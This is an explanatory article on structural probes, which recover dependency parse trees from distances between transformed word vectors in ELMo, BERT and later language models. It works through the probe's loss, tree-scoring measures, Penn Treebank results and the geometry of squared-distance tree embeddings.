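# Structural probes: how parse trees appear as distances between word vectors in language models

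## Parse trees, word vectors and probes

A structural probe is a method for finding grammatical structure in the numbers that a language model computes. A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text, usually to predict a missing word or the next one. For every word of a sentence, it computes a vector, a list of several hundred numbers or more. In 2019, John Hewitt and Christopher Manning of Stanford University studied the vectors from two models, ELMo and BERT. For each model, they found a linear transformation after which the squared distance between two words' vectors roughly matches the number of steps between the words in the sentence's parse tree, a diagram linguists use to show which words belong to which. Neither model had been given parse trees in training.

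Predicting the next word can depend on grammar, so there is reason to expect language models to represent it. Stanford NLP's *Finding Syntax with Structural Probes*, Hewitt's own account of the work, gives the example "The chef who went to the store was out of food". The words "the store was out of food" appear in a row, but the chef is the one out of food, and a model that ties *was* to *store* will predict the wrong continuation. Many researchers have since used probes to look for grammar in language models. The systematic review *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026) covers 147 studies that use probes on transformers, the type of network behind nearly all current language models.

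### Dependency trees

Linguists draw sentence structure in several ways. Structural probes mostly use the dependency tree, in which every word except one hangs from exactly one other word, its head. The exception is the root, usually the main verb. Take the sentence "She ate apples and pears and drank milk", and set aside the two *and*s. The root is *ate*. *She*, *apples* and *drank* hang from it, *pears* hangs from *apples*, and *milk* hangs from *drank*:

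```
ate
├── She
├── apples
│   └── pears
└── drank
    └── milk
```

The tree distance between two words is the number of edges, or links, on the path from one to the other. *Ate* and *apples* are directly linked, so their distance is 1. The path from *pears* to *milk* passes through *apples*, *ate* and *drank*, so their distance is 4, the largest in this sentence.

| | She | ate | apples | pears | drank | milk |
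|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **She** | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| **ate** | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| **apples** | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| **pears** | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| **drank** | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| **milk** | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

A word's depth is the number of edges between it and the root, *ate*, so the *ate* row of the table gives the depths: 0 for *ate*, 1 for *She*, *apples* and *drank*, and 2 for *pears* and *milk*.

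Joining every pair of words at distance 1 in the full table rebuilds the tree, but without arrows, because a distance is the same in both directions. Depths supply the arrows, since the deeper of two joined words is the dependent. Depths alone leave much more of the tree undetermined. *Pears* and *milk* could each hang from any of the three words at depth 1, so nine different trees have the same depths. Neither distances nor depths record the type of a relation, such as that *She* is the subject of *ate* and *apples* its object. *A polar coordinate system represents syntax in large language models* (2024) addresses this gap.

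The tree is partly a matter of convention. Universal Dependencies' *Syntax*, the general guidelines of a project that annotates many languages under one scheme, treats the members of a coordination as equals in principle. A tree cannot express equality, so the guidelines make the first member the head of the others, and this is why *pears* hangs from *apples* and *drank* from *ate*. The project's page on coordination, Universal Dependencies' *conj*, shows a cost of the format: a subject that two verbs share hangs from the first verb only. *She* does the drinking as well as the eating, but lies two edges from *drank*. An enhanced annotation adds the missing link, at the price of no longer being a tree. A model whose vectors placed *She* equally close to both verbs would lose marks against the basic tree, though it would have the meaning right. (The omitted *and*s do no harm. Each hangs from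 the word it introduces, *pears* or *drank*, and nothing hangs from it, so leaving it out changes no other distance.)

Linear distance is how many positions apart two words are in the sentence. In the full sentence, *ate* and *drank* are five positions apart but only one edge apart in the tree, while *pears* and *drank* are two positions apart but three edges apart. Such conflicts are the informative cases, because words that belong together in ordinary English usually stand together, so the two distances tend to agree. Dropping the *and*s and joining each word to the next, which takes no knowledge of grammar, recovers four of the example's five edges and misses only the link from *ate* to *drank*.

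### A vector for every word at every layer

A transformer first splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each token a starting vector. It then updates these vectors in a series of layers. Each layer has an attention step, which brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, and a second step that works on each vector by itself. Both steps add their output to the token's existing vector. Vigneaux, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *Representation of syntax in LLMs through the lens of linear distance*, describe the result as one running vector for each token from the bottom of the network to the top. Researchers can copy this vector at any layer. When a word has several tokens, they average the tokens' vectors to get one for the word.

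BERT has two standard sizes, one with 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, the other with 24 layers and vectors of 1,024. *What do you learn from context?* (2019) examined both. In the smaller model, the example sentence without its *and*s is six points in a 768-dimensional space, and a different six points at each of the 12 layers.

Older methods such as word2vec gave each word in the vocabulary one fixed vector. The vectors in a transformer depend on context, so researchers also call them contextual embeddings. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) demonstrates this with BERT, which gives the word *crane* different vectors in "a crane is flying" and "a crane driver came". Fixed vectors could hardly reflect a parse tree, because the same word can attach to different words in different sentences, as when *apples* attaches to *ate* in one sentence and to *sold* in the next.

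BERT conditions on the words to the left and right, whereas GPT-style models, the kind behind most present-day chatbots, process text from left to right. *Subjective Question Answering* (2020) describes this contrast in some detail. In BERT, the vector for *ate* can therefore depend on *drank*. In a GPT-style model it depends only on "She ate" and would be identical if the sentence went on "and left". If a transformation of that model's vectors brings the two verbs close together, only the vector for *drank* can have been adjusted to the other verb.

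### Linear maps and probes

A linear map turns one vector into another by taking weighted sums, and its weights can be written as a matrix *B*. Each number in the output is the dot product of the input with one row of *B*, found by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* (Chi, Hewitt and Manning, 2020) describes the structural probe this way, with each new coordinate measuring how far the word's vector extends along one direction of the original space.

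Suppose the vectors have three entries and the rows of *B* are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3). The map ignores the middle entry and triples the last, so it sends both (2, 5, 1) and (2, −4, 1) to (2, 3), even though they are 9 units apart. A word's vector has to hold much besides grammar, such as the word's meaning and the text's topic, and a suitable map can remove that information and stretch what remains. But the same matrix applies to every word of every sentence, so it cannot adapt to individual words or sentences. If distances between its outputs follow the parse tree in sentences that weren't used to choose the matrix, the regularity must come from the vectors.

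A probe is a small model that researchers train on the vectors of another model to read out some property of the text. Belinkov (2021) describes the usual procedure in *Probing Classifiers*. Researchers run annotated sentences through a trained language model, collect the vectors at some layer, and train a classifier to predict the annotation, such as whether each word is a noun or a verb, from the vector alone. The language model itself is not changed. The structural probe instead predicts the tree distances between pairs of words or the depths of single words, and its only trainable part is the matrix *B*.

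The alternative is to test behaviour, for example whether a model gives *are* a higher probability than *is* after "The keys to the cabinet". That shows whether the model gets agreement right, but not how. A probe tests a specific form in which the information might exist. Hewitt cautions that a good score shows that the model encodes a property in a way the probe can extract, which is weaker than showing that the model has learned the property. Belinkov points out that researchers train the probe separately from the language model, so the probe's success is a correlation between vectors and annotation and doesn't show whether the model uses that information to predict words. A good score might also reflect parsing that a flexible probe learned from its own training examples. Hewitt and Manning kept their probe linear largely for this reason.

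### Features, and what a list of them leaves out

Much recent research on the inside of language models starts from features of single vectors. Wattenberg and Viégas (2024), in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*, write the idea as

x = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₘvₘ

where *x* is the vector, each *v* is a direction that stands for one feature, and each *a* is the strength of that feature. The vector for *apples* might be a large amount of a "plural" direction plus a large amount of a "food" direction, and so on, with most strengths at zero. If the directions are nearly perpendicular to one another, one recovers the strength of a feature by taking the dot product of *x* with its direction. There can be more features than dimensions, since a space of 768 dimensions has room for many more than 768 directions that are almost perpendicular.

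This view is called the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 11 new papers that used the phrase in 2023 and 447 in 2025. They also collect exceptions. In GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for example, the days of the week lie on a circle, which no single direction can capture. Not all features are directions, then, but the weaker claim that some are is hard to refute. Lee and colleagues recommend that researchers state the hypothesis for one feature, model, layer and dataset at a time.

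Even where this picture holds, it doesn't capture how features are related, because a sum has no order. Wattenberg and Viégas imagine describing a scene by adding a "duck" vector to a "capybara" vector. The result is the same whether the duck is perched on the capybara or the capybara on the duck. Using a separate vector for each word only partly helps. Even if *ate* and *drank* in the example sentence had perfect "verb" features, and *apples*, *pears* and *milk* had perfect "object" features, those features would not tie *milk* to *drank* rather than *ate*. Adding depth does not fix this, as the nine trees above show.

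No tree is needed to link milk with drinking in this sentence, because the two go together anyway. Such cases make it hard to show that a model represents grammar. *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?* (2025) points out that in natural text, plausibility may be enough to assign the roles. The study found that information about who acts on whom has a relatively weak influence on the models' hidden units, though it can be extracted from some of their attention heads. Experimenters can remove the plausibility cue by building sentences in which every pairing makes sense. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) combines 77 occupations with five verbs, including *help* and *visit*, so that the lawyer may help the student or the student the lawyer. Those two sentences differ only in word order.

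Narrower features, such as "object of *drank*", could patch the list, but they require a separate feature for every possible head and fail again when a sentence contains *drank* twice. Other proposals include shared tags that mark two vectors as belonging together and matrices that file one word's features under another's. Recent experiments give some support to the idea that relations have their own representation. In *Cognitive Maps in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers took the activations for a text in which Beth's mother is Alice and replaced the part belonging to Beth with the corresponding part from another text, in which Eve's mother is Daisy. If the relation were stored as an attribute of Eve, the models should have treated Daisy as her mother. They instead recovered that Eve's mother is Alice, as if they had put her name into an existing slot. This experiment tested facts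 stated in a text, and grammar may work differently. The form of the slots is also unsettled. *Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) argues that earlier analyses looked only at pairs of one entity and one attribute and missed how a longer text fits together.

Because a distance belongs to a pair of words, structural probes raise the question of whether a parse tree encoded as distances between word vectors is a different kind of representation from a list of features, or the same list described another way. The probe's linearity does not settle this. Lee and colleagues exclude Hewitt and Manning's work from their survey on the grounds that it used linearity to restrict the probe and did not claim that syntax is a set of directions.

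A parse tree may or may not reduce to per-token features, which are properties that each word's vector holds by itself. Each coordinate that the probe's matrix *B* produces is the dot product of one word's vector with one direction, which is how one reads off a feature. The squared distance between *pears* and *milk* is therefore a sum of squared differences between numbers that each word has on its own. But a feature such as "plural" also means the same thing in every sentence and can be interpreted without looking at the neighbouring words, which may not be true of the numbers that *B* produces. A value of 0.7 on some coordinate might mean "inside the second clause" wherever it occurs, in which case the tree does reduce to per-token features. Or it might mean something only when compared with the values of the other words in the same sentence, in which case anyone who catalogues features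 one word at a time will miss the tree.

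## How the distance and depth probes are trained and what they recover

How we can interpret the numbers that *B* produces depends on how researchers choose the matrix. Hewitt and Manning (2019), in *A Structural Probe for Finding Syntax in Word Representations*, trained it on sentences whose parse trees linguists had already drawn, then measured how much of the tree it recovered in other sentences. They trained another matrix in the same way to recover depth.

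### From two word vectors to one distance

Hewitt and Manning probe one layer of a model at a time. For a sentence of *n* words, a layer provides *n* vectors, h₁ to hₙ, and the distance probe compares any two of them with the formula

d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² = (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))ᵀ (B(hᵢ − hⱼ))

The probe computes the squared distance by subtracting one vector from the other, applying *B* to the difference, and adding up the squares of the resulting entries. For example, with the earlier matrix, whose rows are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 3), the vectors (2, 5, 1) and (4, −4, 2) have the difference (−2, 9, −1). *B* maps this to (−2, −3), so the squared distance is 4 + 9 = 13. Without *B* it would be 86, of which 81 comes from the middle entry, which this matrix discards.

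Hewitt and Manning match the tree distance to the squared vector distance because this consistently worked better than using the unsquared distance, a result explained by the geometry of trees.

Multiplying out the formula gives (hᵢ − hⱼ)ᵀA(hᵢ − hⱼ), where A = BᵀB. Choosing *B* therefore means choosing how to measure distance in the model's original space, ignoring some directions and exaggerating others. Like a tree distance, this distance is never negative and is the same from *ate* to *milk* as from *milk* to *ate*. However, it can be zero between two different vectors if they differ only in directions that *B* discards.

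### The loss and the training data

Hewitt and Manning trained their probes on sentences from the Penn Treebank, a corpus of *Wall Street Journal* text with hand-made parses, which they used in the form of dependency trees. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) uses the standard division of the same corpus and reports 39,831 sentences for training, 1,700 for checking progress during training (the development set) and 2,416 for testing.

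Training minimises a loss, a single number for how badly the probe's distances fit the trees:

Σₛ (1/|s|²) Σᵢ,ⱼ | d_T(wᵢ, wⱼ) − d_B(hᵢ, hⱼ)² |

Here *s* runs over the training sentences, |s| is the number of words in a sentence, and d_T is the number of edges between two words in the parse tree. For every pair of words, the loss adds the absolute difference between the probe's squared distance and d_T. The sum includes both orders of each pair and each word with itself, so a 40-word sentence contributes 1,600 terms and a 10-word sentence contributes 100. Dividing by |s|² prevents the longer sentence from counting sixteen times as much.

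The table uses invented predictions for the example sentence to show the arithmetic. Each cell gives the probe's squared distance, with the true tree distance in brackets.

| | ate | apples | pears | drank | milk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **She** | 1.1 (1) | 1.9 (2) | 2.8 (3) | 2.5 (2) | 3.5 (3) |
| **ate** | | 0.8 (1) | 1.7 (2) | 1.4 (1) | 2.4 (2) |
| **apples** | | | 0.9 (1) | 1.3 (2) | 2.3 (3) |
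| **pears** | | | | 2.2 (3) | 3.2 (4) |
| **drank** | | | | | 1.0 (1) |

The fifteen errors add up to 5.8. Each pair counts twice, which makes 11.6, and dividing by 36 gives a loss of about 0.32 for this sentence.

Training reduces the loss by gradient descent. For each small batch of sentences, the computer works out whether raising or lowering each weight in *B* slightly would reduce the loss, then changes all the weights a little in the direction that reduces it. Hewitt and Manning used batches of 20 sentences and went through the training set at most 40 times. Whenever a pass failed to improve the loss on the development set, they cut the step size to a tenth.

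Hewitt and Manning made *B* square except when they were studying its size, so for vectors of 1,024 numbers it has about a million trainable weights. A probe that large could conceivably learn a good deal about English from 40,000 parsed sentences, so the choice of baselines, discussed below, is important.

### From distances to a tree

A trained probe outputs a distance for each pair of words. In practice these distances are never exactly 1, 2 or 3, so one cannot build the tree by joining the words at distance 1. Hewitt and Manning instead compute the minimum spanning tree, the set of links that connects all the words with the smallest total distance. *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models* (2025) uses Kruskal's algorithm to find this tree. The algorithm goes through the pairs from the shortest distance to the longest and links each pair unless the two words are already connected through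 other links.

In the invented table, the algorithm first links *ate* and *apples* (0.8), then *apples* and *pears* (0.9), *drank* and *milk* (1.0), and *She* and *ate* (1.1). The next shortest pair is *apples* and *drank* (1.3). Linking them connects all six words, so the algorithm stops before it reaches the true edge between *ate* and *drank* (1.4). The resulting tree has four of the sentence's five edges, but it attaches *drank* to *apples* instead of *ate*.

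The usual score for such trees is the undirected unlabelled attachment score, or UUAS. It is the share of true edges that also appear in the probe's tree, without regard to direction or type of relation, so the example scores 80%. Vigneaux and colleagues pool the count over the whole corpus:

UUAS = (true edges that the probe's trees contain, summed over all sentences) / (all true edges)

Each edge then counts once, so long sentences weigh more than short ones. Hewitt and Manning exclude punctuation from the score, as is standard.

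UUAS depends on which words the probe places closest together and hardly at all on longer distances. The distance Spearman correlation takes the longer distances into account. For each word, it compares the ranking of the other words by true distance with their ranking by predicted distance, giving 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. In the example, the ranking for *apples* is correct, with the words one edge away before those two edges away and *milk* last. The ranking for *drank* has two errors, with *apples* before *ate* and *pears* before *She*. Hewitt and Manning average the correlations over all sentences of the same length, and then over the lengths from 5 to 50 words. This range excludes sentences too simple to be informative and sentences too long to be common.

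### The depth probe

For depth the probe needs only one word at a time. It applies a matrix, again called *B* but trained separately, to the word's vector and takes the squared length of the result, ‖Bhᵢ‖² = (Bhᵢ)ᵀ(Bhᵢ). *Introducing Orthogonal Constraint in Structural Probes* (2020) writes the corresponding loss beside the distance loss. In the notation above it is

Σₛ (1/|s|) Σᵢ | depth(wᵢ) − ‖Bhᵢ‖² |

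The depth probe's loss has one term per word, so it is divided by the sentence's length instead of its square. The rest of the training is the same as for the distance probe.

Unlike the distance probe, the depth probe constrains where each sentence's tree sits in the probe space. Distances depend only on differences between vectors, so adding the same vector to every word in a sentence would leave them unchanged. The depth probe uses squared length, which is measured from zero. Since the root has depth 0, the matrix would ideally send the root of every sentence to zero, whether it is *ate*, *announced* or *is*, and every other word to a point whose squared length equals its depth. If a model's vectors allow this, the roots of all sentences must have similar vectors, at least along the directions that the matrix picks out.

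Hewitt and Manning score the depth probe in two ways. Root accuracy is the share of sentences in which the word with the smallest predicted depth is the true root. The norm Spearman correlation compares the true and predicted rankings of a sentence's words by depth, averaged over sentence lengths as before (a vector's *norm* is its length).

Neither probe alone determines the full tree. *Do Neural Language Models Show Preferences for Syntactic Formalisms?* (2020) combines the distance and depth probes to derive trees with a root and directed edges. The standard parsing score it uses requires such trees because the score also depends on each edge's direction.

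### Scores on the Penn Treebank

Hewitt and Manning probed both sizes of BERT as well as ELMo, a model made of recurrent networks, which process a sentence one word at a time. They also trained the same probes on simpler vectors that carry information useful to a parser but should not contain parse trees. The test results were as follows, with UUAS and root accuracy in per cent.

| Vectors | UUAS | Distance Spearman | Root accuracy | Norm Spearman |
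|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-to-right chain (no vectors) | 48.9 | 0.58 | 2.9 | 0.27 |
| ELMo layer 0, no context | 26.8 | 0.44 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Decaying average of ELMo layer 0 | 51.7 | 0.61 | 54.3 | 0.56 |
| Untrained BiLSTM on ELMo layer 0 | 59.8 | 0.73 | 64.4 | 0.75 |
| ELMo layer 1 | 77.0 | 0.83 | 86.5 | 0.87 |
| BERT-base layer 7 | 79.8 | 0.85 | 88.0 | 0.87 |
| BERT-large layer 15 | 82.5 | 0.86 | 89.4 | 0.88 |
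| BERT-large layer 16 | 81.7 | 0.87 | 90.1 | 0.89 |

The chain baseline links each word to the next one without using a probe, and it gets nearly half of the edges right. A model whose vectors recorded only each word's position should be able to match it, but position alone can't produce scores in the high seventies.

ELMo's layer 0 gives each word a vector based only on its spelling, whatever the sentence. A probe with a million weights scores 26.8 on these vectors, which shows that it can't build good trees just by learning which kinds of words tend to go together. One obstacle is that if *the* occurs twice in a sentence, both occurrences have the same vector, so any matrix places them at distance zero and the spanning tree links them to each other.

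The decaying average adds context crudely, by replacing each word's vector with a weighted mixture of all the layer 0 vectors in the sentence. The weights halve with each step away from the word. A probe on these vectors reaches a UUAS of 51.7, barely better than the chain. It can use the mixture to tell which words are close by, but apparently not much else.

For the last baseline, Hewitt and Manning passed the layer 0 vectors through a bidirectional recurrent network (BiLSTM) of the same size as ELMo's, with random weights. This network has the same capacity to combine words as ELMo's first layer but has learned nothing from text, so it is the baseline to compare ELMo with. It scored 59.8. ELMo scored 17.2 points higher, and that difference is due to its training on text. Hewitt and Manning found that the trees from the untrained network were mostly chains with simple deviations, while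 the trees from ELMo and BERT include long links that skip over whole phrases.

All the baselines that use vectors derive from ELMo. The table has no untrained BERT, so we can't tell how much of BERT's 82.5 a transformer with random weights would reach. Vigneaux and colleagues ran a related test on a transformer. They probed a version of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, that had been trained on sentences with the words in random order. On the development set, its UUAS did not exceed 9.3 at any layer. The model had learned a great deal about which words occur together, but the probe could not recover trees from this. Researchers later used control tasks to examine whether the gap between a real model and a baseline measures only the model's knowledge or also what the probe learned from better inputs.

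The models rank in the same order on depth as on distance, but layer 0 vectors, which give worse trees than the chain, pick out the root in 54.3% of sentences, against 2.9% for the chain. A word's form is a good guide to its depth, presumably because the root is usually a verb and words like *the* are near the bottom of the tree. The decaying average scores exactly the same as layer 0, so averaging in nearby words doesn't help. A single word's vector could therefore encode depth more easily than distance, and a good depth score is weaker evidence that a model has inferred the structure of a particular sentence. Even so, BERT-large finds the root in about 90% of sentences, far more than the layer 0 vectors do.

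At a UUAS of 82.5, the probe gets about three of the 19 edges wrong in a 20-word sentence. Hewitt and Manning concluded that "entire syntax trees are embedded implicitly in deep models' vector geometry". The score supports this for the overall shape of the trees and a large majority of the links better than it does for each complete tree. The high distance correlations also support it for the overall shape, because they include pairs of words that are far apart. Printed as a grid of light and dark squares, BERT-large's distances for a sentence look much like the grid for its true tree, with the same blocks for phrases and clauses.

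### Which layers, and which models

Hewitt and Manning's best UUAS came at layer 15 of 24 for BERT-large and layer 7 of 12 for BERT-base. Scores rise from the bottom of the network and fall again towards the top. The best layer can depend on the measure. In BERT-large, layer 16 recovers slightly fewer edges than layer 15 but does slightly better on both correlations and on finding the root.

Most later work has also found the best scores in the middle layers. Agarwal and colleagues trained distance probes on every layer of 32 models, with up to 8 billion parameters, and found that UUAS usually peaks in the middle layers, for most models in the first half of the network. T5 with 3 billion parameters scores low at most layers but above 70 at layer 13, so probing a few layers at random would probably have missed its trees. *Derivational Probing* (2025) found that scores for both sizes of BERT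 level off around the middle but do not fall afterwards, probably because the paper's method represents a word by a weighted average of all layers up to the one in question, so the probe can still use the middle layers.

In 2026 Vigneaux and colleagues repeated the experiment on the Penn Treebank with five models. For BERT-base, GPT-2 and ModernBERT, they also took vectors from inside the layers, between the attention step and the step after it.

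| Model | Context | Layers | Peak UUAS | Where it peaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | both sides | 12 | 81.5 | within layer 8 |
| DeBERTa-v3-base | both sides | 12 | 78.8 | after layer 9 |
| GPT-J-6B | left only | 28 | 78.3 | after layer 8 |
| GPT-2-base | left only | 12 | 77.6 | within layer 8 |
| ModernBERT-base | both sides | 22 | 76.2 | within layer 15 |

These are development-set scores, so they are not strictly comparable with the 2019 test scores. BERT-base was in the middle of Hewitt and Manning's ranking but is at the top here, three points ahead of the far larger GPT-J. Its lead doesn't seem to come mainly from using the words on both sides, since GPT-2 uses only the left context and still beats ModernBERT. More recent training doesn't seem to be the main factor either. But the scores are close together, and Vigneaux and colleagues trained only one probe for each point in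 each model, so it is unclear how much a second run would change the order.

UUAS scores depend on the treebank and annotation scheme, which makes the lower scores reported for newer models hard to interpret. *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies* (Chen and Chin, 2026) reports distance probes trained on 13 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion parameters. The models' best layers reached a UUAS between 56 and 67 and a distance correlation between 0.65 and 0.76. Scores showed the usual rise to a plateau in the middle of the network, then declined moderately near the output. The sentences came from the English Web Treebank, annotated under the Universal Dependencies scheme. Chen and Chin trained no probes on the Penn Treebank, so one can't tell how much of the drop from a UUAS of around 80 is due to the models and how much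 to the text and annotation. Agarwal and colleagues probed several models from the same families on the Penn Treebank, but with trees produced by an automatic parser.

### How many dimensions the trees take up

A probe matrix with *k* rows maps each word vector into a space of *k* dimensions. Hewitt and Manning trained probes with different values of *k* to find out how many dimensions the trees require. UUAS improved as *k* grew to 64 or 128, but no further. This held for ELMo and both sizes of BERT, although BERT-base has shorter vectors than the other two. Hewitt and Manning found the agreement curious but did not explain it.

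At *k* = 64, the probe for BERT-large has about 65,000 weights, a sixteenth of the square matrix, and recovers trees about as well. The high scores therefore don't depend on having a million weights, which is some evidence against the worry that the probe learned to parse from its training set. The result also fits Hewitt and Manning's expectation that a model would use only part of its space for grammar. *Finding Universal Grammatical Relations in Multilingual BERT* calls the part spanned by the rows of *B* the "syntactic subspace", and studies the mapped vectors themselves as well as the distances between them.

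The number is specific to this kind of probe on these models. Beyond it, further dimensions stop helping a linear map reproduce tree distances, but grammatical information that doesn't affect those distances could lie anywhere else in the space. Later studies have mostly adopted the figure. Vigneaux and colleagues and Chen and Chin both fix *k* at 64, while Agarwal and colleagues use 256 for models whose vectors are mostly much longer than BERT's.

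### A strict hypothesis

Hewitt and Manning describe the idea they test as "an extremely strict notion" of syntactic knowledge. It is strict partly because of how many distances the probe must get right. Parsing a 20-word sentence only requires finding the head of each word, which fixes 19 links. The distance probe has to get 190 distances right, including those between words such as the second and the nineteenth, which may have no grammatical relation except a path of six edges.

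The same matrix must also work for all sentences. Hewitt and Manning compare this to the well-known finding that, in older word vectors, the step from *man* to *woman* resembles the step from *king* to *queen*. Both are claims about the layout of the whole space, and they would mean little if the directions had to be chosen again for each example.

Distances make some grammatical behaviour easy to explain, such as the agreement of *are* with *keys* in "The keys to the cabinet are on the table". In the tree, *keys* is one edge from the verb and *cabinet* is further away, so a model that represented tree distance could match the verb to the closest noun. Stanford NLP illustrates this with four sentences, each adding more plural nouns between a singular subject and its verb. In the probe space of BERT-large, subject and verb stay close in all four, though some of the trees contain mistakes that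 no parser would make, such as attaching *the* to a verb. Subject and verb mostly stay close even when the verb is wrongly plural, so BERT isn't merely pairing the verb with a noun of the same number. Hewitt presents this as an illustration, not a test, because the model was given the whole sentence, including the verb form that a speaker would have to choose.

Hewitt and Manning also expect a distance probe to be less sensitive to disputes about grammar than a probe trained to name each word's head. Linguists disagree about whether the preposition or the noun is the head of a phrase like *to the store*, and there are similar disputes over articles and auxiliary verbs. A head probe would penalise a model for following a different convention from the probe's training data, but a model can attach a few words differently and still have nearly the same distances overall.

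The reviewers of the 2019 paper pointed out that one might probe for heads alone. Hewitt and Manning agreed that other probes are reasonable, and that a deep neural network trained on the same vectors would almost certainly parse better than their probe. *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser* (2020) compared the probe with a more traditional parser that has the same parameters. Hewitt and Manning aimed to test whether the vectors have one particular geometry, rather than to parse accurately. A model could fail this test and still encode the head of every word in some other form.

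## Why the squared distance fits a tree

Hewitt and Manning left open why squared distance worked better in their probe than plain distance. They suggested that squaring might make the loss easier to minimise. They also noted that squared distance can break the triangle inequality, the rule that a detour is never shorter than the direct route. Three points on a line at 0, 1 and 2 have squared distances of 1 between neighbours and 4 between the ends, so the detour through the middle point totals only 2. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (Coenen, Reif and colleagues, 2019) offered a geometric explanation. Points can be placed so that their squared distances exactly match the distances in any tree, which is impossible with plain distances if the tree branches.

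### Plain distance fails at the first branching

In the example sentence, *She*, *apples* and *drank* all connect directly to *ate* in the parse tree. Suppose we could place the words so that the ordinary distance between any two equals their tree distance. *She* and *apples* would each lie 1 away from *ate* and 2 away from each other. Two steps of length 1 cover a distance of 2 only if they run in a straight line, so *apples* must lie directly opposite *She*, with *ate* halfway between. By the same reasoning, *drank* must also lie directly opposite *She*. *Apples* and *drank* would then occupy the same point, which contradicts their tree distance of 2. This argument holds in any number of dimensions.

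Every tree in which some word has three neighbours contains this pattern, so plain distance can reproduce only chains. The paper *Isometric Embeddings of Finite Metric Trees* (2020) states the same result for trees whose edges have any lengths, provided they have at least three leaves (nodes with only one neighbour).

Plain distance can still approximate the distances in a tree. If we place the three words around *ate* at angles of 120 degrees, each pair is √3 ≈ 1.73 apart instead of 2, and for larger trees the unavoidable error grows very slowly with size. Since a probe never fits its trees exactly, the impossibility proof alone doesn't explain why squaring helps. The other half of the explanation is that squared distance has a simple exact solution.

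### One perpendicular step for each edge

By Pythagoras' theorem, squared distances add when steps are perpendicular. A point one unit east and one unit north of the start is at a squared distance of 2 from it, and moving one unit straight up makes that 3. Coenen and colleagues therefore call a placement of a tree's nodes a Pythagorean embedding if the squared distance between any two nodes equals their tree distance.

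They prove that every tree has one by building it. The root goes at zero. Every other word goes at its head's position plus a step of length 1 in a new direction, perpendicular to all the directions used so far. Writing e₁ to e₅ for the five directions that the example sentence needs, the construction gives:

| Word | Position | Coordinates |
|---|---|---|
| ate | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
| She | e₁ | (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) |
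| apples | e₂ | (0, 1, 0, 0, 0) |
| drank | e₃ | (0, 0, 1, 0, 0) |
| pears | e₂ + e₄ | (0, 1, 0, 1, 0) |
| milk | e₃ + e₅ | (0, 0, 1, 0, 1) |

The difference between *pears* and *milk* is e₂ + e₄ − e₃ − e₅. Its squared length is 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4, which is the tree distance between the two words. For *apples* and *pears*, the shared step e₂ cancels, leaving e₄, and the squared distance is 1. In general, when we subtract one word's position from another's, the steps they share from the root cancel, leaving one perpendicular step of length 1 for each edge on the path between them.

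These positions would also fit the depth probe. The squared length of a word's vector is the number of steps from zero to that word, so *pears* has squared length 2 and depth 2. Hewitt and Manning trained separate matrices for distance and depth, but in the ideal case a single set of points fits both.

Since all the coordinates are 0 or 1, the words sit at corners of a five-dimensional cube. The squared distance between two words is the number of coordinates in which they differ, which is also the sum of the absolute differences between their coordinates. Hewitt and Manning also left open whether some distance other than the Euclidean one would suit trees. The sum of absolute differences fits any finite tree exactly, and *Isometric Embeddings of Finite Metric Trees* proves that *n* dimensions are enough if the tree has at most 2*n* leaves. The example tree has three leaves (*She*, *pears*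 and *milk*), so it fits in a plane, with *ate* at (0, 0), *She* at (0, 1), *apples* and *pears* at (1, 0) and (2, 0), and *drank* and *milk* at (−1, 0) and (−2, 0). However, unlike squared Euclidean distance, this distance changes when the points rotate. Coenen and colleagues say in a companion note on the website of PAIR, a Google research group, that the match depends strongly on lining the points up with the axes.

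### The shape is fixed

Any two Pythagorean embeddings of a tree differ only by a rotation, a reflection or a shift, because the distances between points determine their arrangement. So if the squared distances between a model's word vectors, after the probe's map, exactly matched the distances in the parse tree, every edge would have length 1 and be perpendicular to every other edge in the sentence, including edges in distant clauses.

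Biologists have used the same geometry for family trees of species, in which edges have different lengths. Layer and Rhodes (2016), in *Phylogenetic trees and Euclidean embeddings*, give an edge of length w a step of length √w, so that every squared distance equals the total length of the path. They also derive properties that hold for any such embedding. The dot product of two difference vectors is the length of the stretch their paths share, negative if the paths run along it in opposite directions. In the example, the vector from *ate* to *pears* and the vector from *milk* to *pears* have dot product 2, because their paths share the two edges between *ate* and *pears*. If two groups of words span parts of the tree with no edge in common, vectors between words in one group are perpendicular to vectors between words in the other. For example, the vector from *apples* to *pears* is perpendicular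 to the vector from *drank* to *milk*.

Layer and Rhodes also show that no three points in an exact tree embedding form an obtuse angle, so no three lie on a line. This removes the drawback that Hewitt and Manning noted, because squared distances break the triangle inequality only when three points form an obtuse angle.

### Other powers

Coenen and colleagues also consider other powers of the distance. In a power-*p* embedding, the distance between two vectors, raised to the power *p*, equals the tree distance between their nodes, so *p* = 1 is plain distance and *p* = 2 is the Pythagorean case. They prove that for every *p* below 2, some tree has no power-*p* embedding.

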